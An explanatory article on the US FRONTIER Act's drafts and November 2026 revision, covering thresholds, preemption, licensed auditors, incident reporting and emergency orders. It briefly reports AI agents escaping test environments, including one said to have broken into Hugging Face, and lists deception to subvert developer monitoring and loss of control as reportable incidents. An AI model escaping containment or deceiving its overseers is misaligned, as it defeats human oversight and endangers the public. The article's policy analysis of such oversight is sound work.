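# The revised FRONTIER Act of November 2026: federal orders to correct frontier AI, with stronger state laws preserved

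## What the plan proposes and what a reader needs to know first

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) is a bill in the United States House of Representatives that would put the companies building the most powerful AI models under federal oversight. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a revised version on 19 November 2026. Its main provisions would let federal officials issue a corrective order, a binding instruction to make specific changes, to a developer that has not done enough about a catastrophic risk, and would let states keep laws stricter than the federal rules. Trahan's office published only a plain-language, section-by-section summary and promised the full text later, according to the copy of the release at Targeted News Service.

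A summary has no legal force. Courts and company lawyers work from the text of a law, and its effect can depend heavily on whether officials "may" or "must" issue an order, or on what counts as doing enough. Until the text appears, the November plan describes what Trahan wants the law to do.

Trahan described the revised bill in a 1 December op-ed, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). She wrote that independent evaluators would get "embedded access" to the largest AI laboratories. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, as well as near misses that could have caused serious harm. Officials could order corrections or pause a model when its developer fails to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk. Trahan said she revised the bill in response to months of feedback and the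 speed at which the risks are changing. She singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

### The sponsors

Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has primary jurisdiction over the bill. She worked on the earlier versions with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He is the formal sponsor of the July bill, H.R. 9925, and she is one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

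Obernolte chairs the House Research and Technology Subcommittee. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced his separate bill to write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An administration can close or reshape an office much more easily if it rests only on executive decisions than if it is established by statute.

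Four other members joined the two leads in July, which made three Republicans and three Democrats in all. Their statements, collected in Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), show that they wanted rather different things from the same bill:

- Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it reached only a handful of companies with heavy spending on AI research and development, and left start-ups alone.
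- Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Such incidents, Houchin argued, should not stay behind closed doors.
- Scott Peters, a California Democrat, had supported the June draft in order to get a better bill out of it, and preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork".
- Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, spoke of "a four-alarm fire" and called the bill imperfect and only a first step. By late August he was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported.

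Cosponsors sign on to a particular bill, so these names do not carry over to a new one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is "not formally on the new bill", although Trahan has said that the two are still talking. State law is a likely point of disagreement. In July Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and Trahan herself praised "a single, clear national standard". A federal floor would not provide a single standard, because developers would have to meet both the federal standard and any stricter state standard.

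### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each bill needs a measurable test because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, and the July bill uses the amount of computation in training. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it covers any foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. A data center performing 10¹⁹ operations a second would reach that threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

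The count includes the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and a year later substantially retrains it using another 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model counts as a frontier model. One weakness of a fixed threshold is that training methods improve, so in a few years a model below it may be able to do what only models above it can do today.

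Under the July bill, any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The requirements come in tiers based on the developer's size. A covered developer is a company large enough, by revenue or AI spending, to fall under a bill's duties. If a firm of forty people sells a tax-advice service built on a model it rents from a big laboratory, the laboratory is the covered developer. The firm has no duties under the bill, however many customers it has, because it hasn't trained a model near the threshold.

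The bills address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harms. Under the July bill, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a harm counts if it could leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Because the definition covers harms that could happen, a model able to talk an amateur through making a nerve agent would pose a catastrophic risk before anyone had tried it. The definition would not cover a chatbot whose bad medical advice kills one patient, and the patient's family would have to rely on other law.

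Outside evaluation means people independent of the developer test its models and safeguards. Developers already run their own tests, which Trahan compares to companies grading "their own homework". The July bill relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that the federal government would license to audit developers.

The embedded access in the November plan suggests closer and more continuous contact. An evaluator working inside a laboratory might spend a month trying to get an unreleased model to help write malware, and find that its safeguards fail whenever the request is in Portuguese. An auditor who came once a year to read the company's documents would probably miss that. If the fault was serious enough to create a catastrophic risk and the company didn't fix it, officials could order the company to repair that particular safeguard. The July bill already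 included a less targeted emergency power, which let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can specify in a statute how much the states may still regulate. States acted on AI before Congress did. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, New York has passed its RAISE Act, and Illinois has the first state law to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier laboratories.

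Suppose Congress required an outside audit every two years, while one state had no audit law and another required an audit every year. If the federal rule were a floor, every covered developer would need an audit every two years, and those subject to the stricter state's law would still need one every year. If the federal rule were a ceiling, no state could require audits more often than every two years, so the stricter state's annual requirement would no longer apply.

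The choice matters more for AI than the example may suggest, because a laboratory usually trains one model for the whole country and can hardly keep a separately audited version for a single state. Under a floor, the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for everyone. Supporters of strict rules welcome that, but supporters of uniform rules object. In June, Obernolte and Trahan argued for uniform rules in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines".

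By December Trahan was instead stressing that California remains home to many of the top AI companies, although its transparency law has been in force since January. This is some evidence that one such state law does not drive developers away, but it provides little evidence about the cost of complying with several stricter and conflicting laws at once, which is what advocates of a ceiling worry about.

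Congress can also block state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. Trahan recalls that in 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### How a House bill becomes law

Members of Congress often start with a discussion draft, a text they circulate for comment. It has no bill number, and members can't vote on it. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. To introduce a bill, a member files it, and the House then numbers it and refers it to one or more committees. H.R. 9925, which contains one part of the June draft, went to Energy and Commerce on 23 July and also to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, each for the provisions in its own field.

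A committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members propose and vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill on. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides what the committee takes up, and most bills never get a markup. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Approval in committee does not guarantee a vote of the full House either, because the majority's leaders control the schedule. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the floor by 17 September. A bill that reaches the floor needs a simple majority. The Senate must then pass the same text, and a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes there to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the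 bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

All votes on a bill must take place within one two-year Congress. The current one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Members can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number, its cosponsors must sign on again, and it goes back to the committee stage.

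Trahan released her revision about six weeks before that date. She could try to substitute the new text for the old at a markup of H.R. 9925 or introduce it as a separate bill, but the January deadline applies either way. Waiting has some appeal for her because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so from January they will choose the committee chairs and control the floor. But the presidency does not change hands until 2029, so a bill passed by a Democratic Congress could still face a veto.

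### The three versions

The plan has gone through three versions in under six months, and their treatment of state law has changed each time:

- **4 June 2026, discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.** It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years and left alone those on how people use and deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
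- **23 July 2026, the FRONTIER Act as introduced (H.R. 9925).** It would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, in order to prevent a patchwork of state rules.
- **19 November 2026, Trahan's revision, in summary form.** It would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in force.

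## June 2026: a draft that would have frozen state laws for three years

### The White House push for one national rule

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, the ban's supporters tried to put a similar one into the annual defense bill. Attorneys general from 36 states wrote to Congress that November to oppose it, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), and the defense text published on 7 December contained no ban. Four days later, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws.

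A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so this one took indirect routes. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gave several agencies work to do until Congress passed one:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order suggested some legal arguments, for instance that a state was unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce.
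- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a recommendation to Congress for a law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the policy.

The order barred the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (other than general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. This limit applied only to the recommendation to Congress, not to the task force's lawsuits.

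In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that states not regulate AI development, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. The framework also urged Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

The legal campaign went more slowly. In April the Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes it as the only state AI law that the December order had singled out. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Its announcement did not mention the task force, and the Commerce Department's list, due on 11 March, had still not appeared when the law firm Jenner & Block published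 *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

On 2 June Trump signed another order, this one on the AI models themselves. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, and directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

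All of this is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) nevertheless called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, and noted that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier order on AI safety. The shift was more in attitude than in law, since a company that declined to take part would face no penalty under the order. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside it.

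### What the draft would have required

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act two days later. The draft drew on a dozen existing bills, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists, and much of it concerned the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The first of its four titles dealt with frontier models. It would have barred states from regulating AI development, as the White House had asked in March. But it also included several strict requirements for companies, an approach the administration had been skeptical of, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

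The draft would have placed the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A lower tier began at $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A company with $200 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold would have had to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. It would not have needed a frontier AI framework or an outside audit.

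A large developer would have needed both. It would have had to publish and follow its framework, which had to explain how the company decides that a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Roll Call reported that the framework also had to cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that such a model could evade human oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

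An independent verification organization would audit each large developer within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditors would see unredacted company material and assess both whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough, since a company can fully comply with a weak one. They could refer violations to the federal or state attorneys general, and would have to in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The draft also shielded auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That protection might draw more firms into risky work, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

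The whistleblower section covered employees and independent contractors who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay and interest.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, would license the auditors and receive their reports. The draft authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its current appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending bill. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that without federal workers to pursue violations, "it's just words on paper".

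### The preemption clause

Under the draft, no state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of any AI model, according to McGuireWoods. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws of this kind as well as from passing new ones.

The draft defined development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", which includes collecting data, training and testing. States would have kept their power over AI from deployment onward, including how companies offer and distribute AI products and how people use them. They would also have kept laws of general applicability, which are not specific to AI, and people could still have sued under the common law, for example over a defective product.

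Trahan's office sorted the main state laws into groups:

- The frontier safety laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315, then awaiting the governor's signature) would be "federalized". National rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers would take their place, and state attorneys general could enforce those rules.
- California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, would lose its force. So would part of SB 942, a California law that requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate.
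- Laws on civil rights, workplace protection, copyright, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material would stay, as would laws on the use of AI.

The office used the word "federalized," but, as Roll Call noted, the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper and the Future of Privacy Forum both read the clause as covering all three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law, but that is hard to reconcile with the office's own list. The federal replacement would have differed from the state laws in some details. For example, New York and Illinois require critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while the draft allowed 15 days unless someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

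The ban also covered far more companies than the federal duties did. It applied to the development of any AI model, while the duties applied only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so a ten-person company that trains a small model must publish its data summary in California today. Under the draft, neither California nor the federal government would have required one. Trahan's office presented this as a benefit for start-ups and open-source developers. State lawmakers who opposed the draft saw it as a ban without a federal framework to replace the state laws.

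Preemption and the federal transparency and audit requirements would all have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office argued that this would force Congress to keep returning to the subject. Preemption would have begun at enactment, but the first federal audit could have come as much as a year later.

### Where development ends

The sponsors said states could still protect people from harmful AI products, but this depends on the distinction between development and deployment. More than 130 organizations criticized that distinction in a letter of 18 June, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026).

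Their argument begins with a state law that forbids an AI product from walking a user through building a bioweapon. The law is written to regulate the product in use, but the developer would comply mainly by training the model differently, because AI companies treat filters added afterward as a weak last defense. The developer can therefore argue in court that the law really regulates training and that federal law preempts it. The letter cited a similar argument about California's AB 1064, a bill against deploying systems that pose certain risks to children. When the legislature advanced the bill, critics said it would force companies to change how they train their models.

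The draft's wording reasonably answers part of this. It applied only to laws *specifically* regulating development and expressly exempted laws on the offering and use of AI. A court could well decide that a rule about what a product may do to its users regulates use, regardless of the engineering needed to comply. Some of the letter's examples are weak for the same reason. It cites an Arkansas law requiring self-driving cars to be able to cross railroad tracks safely before they may operate, which looks like a condition for using the road.

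The Future of Privacy Forum thought that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive under the draft, but was less sure about laws that require changes to training, testing or design before release. Many state laws regulate both use and development, for example by requiring a risk assessment before an employer starts to use a hiring system. The state lawmakers pointed to laws on models trained on child abuse material. A general ban on possessing such material would stand under the draft, but a state law written specifically to keep it out of AI training data would clearly regulate development.

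The letter's other point holds even if the states would win most of these cases. A state attorney general with a small budget may never bring a case that could mean years of litigation against very rich companies. The Colorado lawsuit shows the concern is realistic, since xAI and the Justice Department were already fighting a state AI law in court without any preemption statute to rely on.

### The reception

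The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), co-chairs Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. They named no particular provision. Preemption is a likely reason, since the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) had urged the commission in March to oppose it. The co-chairs probably welcomed some of the rest of the draft, which included two of Lieu's own bills and one of Foushee's.

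Union presidents Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants answered with a "Hard no". In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. In a 16 June letter to Congress, posted by ARI (2026), state lawmakers from 42 states said the draft would limit what they could do while the technology was changing fast.

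ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft was out. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said that the bill turned the existing floor under state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control and supported the outside auditors, but did not think these justified preemption.

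The 130 organizations took a similar view. They liked the standards work and the transparency rules, but asked why Congress should have to "buy" them with a ban on state regulation. They wanted a strong federal floor that states could build on. They also complained that the draft would not make any company keep a dangerous product off the market. That seems like a fair description of officials' powers under the draft. It provided for fines and court injunctions when a developer broke the rules, but the summary from Trahan's office mentions no power for an agency to order changes to a model.

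Opposition also came from the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which the group feared would expose trade secrets.

### The sponsors' case

Obernolte and Trahan argued that only a few states had frontier safety laws, and that people in the others deserved the same protection. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in a Bloomberg Government op-ed. This is a good argument for federal rules, but it does not show that states should be barred from adding to them, because a federal minimum would also protect people in every state.

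The case for a ceiling depends on the cost of having many different rules. Erin Houchin made it most directly, warning in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that fifty different state laws could leave the United States behind China. Opponents replied that there was no patchwork because states had deliberately written their few laws to match. For frontier safety that was largely true in June, when the three state laws shared most of their structure. The sponsors could still argue that three similar laws are weak evidence of what twenty states might do later.

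They also addressed the fear that a friendly administration would not enforce the federal rules. State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and sue under the national standard, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". But the Washington Examiner reported that the federal government could halt a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. If so, the safeguard would be weakest against an administration that wanted to protect a developer, because it could file a case and then pursue it halfheartedly.

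### What the sponsors accepted

Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that, five days after the release, Trahan still hoped for action that year and said the framework was open to changes. Some of the objections seem to have influenced the bill that followed in July. It kept the frontier safety part of the draft but narrowed the preemption clause, which partly addressed the complaint that the ban could cover laws on unrelated subjects. Its emergency power partly answered critics who said the draft could not keep a dangerous product off the market.

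The July bill did not meet the critics' main demand, a federal floor.

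## July 2026: the FRONTIER Act as introduced

H.R. 9925 is 74 pages long, a little over a quarter the length of the June draft. Obernolte and Trahan kept the rules on frontier models and left out most of the rest. They cut the workforce and research provisions, but also the whistleblower section and the $100 million a year for CAISI.

### Who the bill covers

The bill divides frontier developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier has all the duties of the lower ones as well.

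| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; get a yearly compliance audit; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use of its models |
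| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an IVO to assess, on a continuing basis, whether its safety measures are good enough |

The dollar figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates.

The June draft based companies' duties on revenue alone. It would have given the heaviest duties to a company that has a frontier model and earns $600 million a year, but has spent only $800 million on AI development in three years. The July bill puts that company in the lowest tier.

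Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but sees a loophole in the double test. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything and still not count as very large. Under the bill's text, a company with less than $50 million in revenue would not even count as a large developer, so it would need no framework and no audit. The model report is due only when a company releases a model to others. If the company kept its models in-house, it would therefore have no obligations to the government until it had an incident to report. King proposes making either test sufficient, which would need only a small change of wording.

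The affiliate rule might cover some of these companies, because a laboratory with a rich parent company would have to count the parent's revenue. But the definition requires control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it excludes a parent that owns the laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting error.

King also complains that the government can raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The bill tells officials to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the threshold, but such improvements are normally a reason to lower it.

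### Model reports, frameworks and compliance audits

A frontier developer must publish its model report by the day it releases the model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment the developer made under its framework. A developer in the lowest tier needs no framework, so it may have no results to publish. The developer must also publish a new report after a substantial modification, such as releasing the model's weights. It may black out trade secrets and details of its safeguards if it explains why.

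A large developer's framework has to set out, among other things:

- the thresholds at which the company treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic
- how it tests for those capabilities, and how it uses outside parties to check
- how it protects model weights from theft
- how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

The company must have the framework in place within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later, and must then comply with it. The company can change the framework, but if the change is significant, it must publish a justification within 30 days. This part of the bill does not stop a company from weakening its framework, although federal minimum requirements may limit how far it can go.

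Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The company picks the auditor, who does not need a federal license. The company may pay for the audit as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. King compares this audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see that the student answered the question. Judging whether the argument is sound takes much longer, and the bill reserves that kind of review for very large developers.

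Large developers must also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This matters because a laboratory may use its strongest model for months before anyone outside can test it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, praised the bill partly because outside evaluation would give the government insight into this internal use.

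A large developer must register and name its main owners. Without a current registration, it may not develop or operate a frontier model. The fine for ignoring this is $10,000 a day, but a company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years spends more than $900,000 a day.

### The Under Secretary and the 180-day rules

The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Under secretaries normally need the Senate's consent, but the Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint lower-ranking officers alone. Skipping Senate confirmation would fill the post faster. It would also leave the official who licenses the auditors dependent on the Secretary, since the bill sets no fixed term and no protection against dismissal.

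The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write three sets of rules, after inviting public comment on each:

- minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks
- licensing and oversight of IVOs
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties.

That is a short time for an office that would first have to hire its staff. The bill authorizes no specific budget for the office, and the fees from developers cover only the cost of registration. The bill gives no role to CAISI, which already tests advanced models. King accepts this because CAISI lacks regulatory authority, but still wants Congress to fund its technical work heavily.

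The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but the bill is less clear. It directs the Under Secretary to issue the requirements, yet the section that obliges companies to adopt a framework refers only to its own list of what the framework must contain. A court would probably still read the bill as making frameworks meet the minimum requirements, since the requirements would otherwise have no purpose.

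State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would first have to opt in to receive the companies' reports, under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. As under the June draft, a state's lawsuit would pause if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations. It could resume if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding ruling on the merits, so the federal government could not end a state's case by filing its own and dropping it.

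### How the licensed auditors would work

King traces the idea behind IVOs to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. Under that proposal, the government sets the goal, and licensed private regulators compete over how best to reach it. This spares Congress from writing today's testing methods into a law that may last for decades.

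To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the organization independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license in certain cases, such as if the IVO's methods became obsolete or it departed seriously from its plan. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. It would have a defense if it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer had not carried out.

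The developer chooses its IVO. The text does not specify who pays, but it says the developer "shall retain" the IVO, which suggests that in practice the developer pays. It leaves the Under Secretary to write the rules on conflicts of interest. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer may also prefer one that is easy to satisfy. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the firms that rated the mortgage securities they were selling.

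Few companies would meet the test for a very large developer, so one client could provide most of an IVO's income. The bill addresses this mainly by allowing licenses to be revoked and by requiring a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, on whether IVOs are really independent. Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill keeps the June draft's liability shield, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO.

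### What follows a bad assessment

An IVO has to report at least every six months, and its review covers models that the company uses only internally. If it finds a weakness, the bill sets this timetable:

- **Day 0:** the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
- **By day 14:** the company tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
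- **Within seven days of that reply:** the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
- **By day 30:** the company sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

No provision expressly requires the company to make the corrections. It can be fined for refusing to hire an IVO, denying access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts. A company that replied on day 14 that it would change nothing would have met the deadline for replying. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check on progress, but that would produce another report.

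The licensing rules must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so it may well mean corrections by them. It could also mean corrections by developers, which might give officials more power.

A company can face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking a promise in its own framework, but mainly bad publicity for keeping a framework that its IVO considers too weak. The publicity could still put considerable pressure on the company, because a published warning would worry investors and help anyone who later sued.

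If the IVO concludes that a model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can then issue an emergency order. The bill provides little between a recommendation and an emergency order. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification approach, welcomed the bill but asked for government tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The corrective orders in the November revision address this criticism.

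The standard that IVOs apply is also open to dispute. A company's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is an average of ten deaths a year. If the model's medical uses would save more than ten lives a year, the safeguards would be acceptable under a simple reading of the standard. Many people would want a firm limit on a risk of that size whatever the benefits.

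In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objected that the bill leaves this cost-benefit analysis, and the decision to release a dangerous model, to companies with a strong incentive to release it. He is right about the release decision, because a developer needs no approval from the government or its IVO. He is only partly right about the analysis, because the IVO of a very large developer makes its own judgment by the same standard, though developers in the lower tiers would have no such check.

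### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents, whatever their size. The text lists four kinds:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (exfiltration means copying them out of the company's systems).
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- "Loss of control" of a frontier model.
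- A model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The text does not define loss of control, which will probably be the most contested of the four, and its list does not include near misses. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment that month and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Most people would call that a loss of control, but a developer might say that it could have stopped the agent at any time.

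A developer has 72 hours to report to the Under Secretary once it has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Unlike the June draft, this matches the deadline in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, which leaves some doubt about whether a developer that has told law enforcement must also tell the Under Secretary. A final text should settle this, since the Under Secretary most needs to hear about the most urgent incidents.

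ARI's complaint that the bill has no avenue for whistleblowers to report violations is slightly too strong. The confidential reporting system is open to any "member of the public", which would include an engineer who sees a company hiding a theft of model weights. But the system only takes reports of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds the company ignoring its own framework could not use it unless an incident had followed. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

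The bigger loss is the June draft's protection against retaliation, which the July bill does not replace. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and that protection would probably survive because the preemption clause covers disclosures and reports "by a developer", which does not naturally describe an employee acting against the company's wishes. Employees in states without such a law would not benefit.

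### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. This power would apply to every frontier developer, including a well-funded company with no revenue, which the audits would not cover.

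The bill does not make clear how dangerous a model must be before the Secretary can use this power. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone has tried to misuse it. Read literally, the definition could let the Secretary use the power on any such model immediately. A court would probably give more weight to the word "imminent", but the wording leaves an eager Secretary some discretion.

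There are two stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can issue this on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. **Final order.** This needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and the Secretary can issue it only while a provisional order is in force. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

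A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal.

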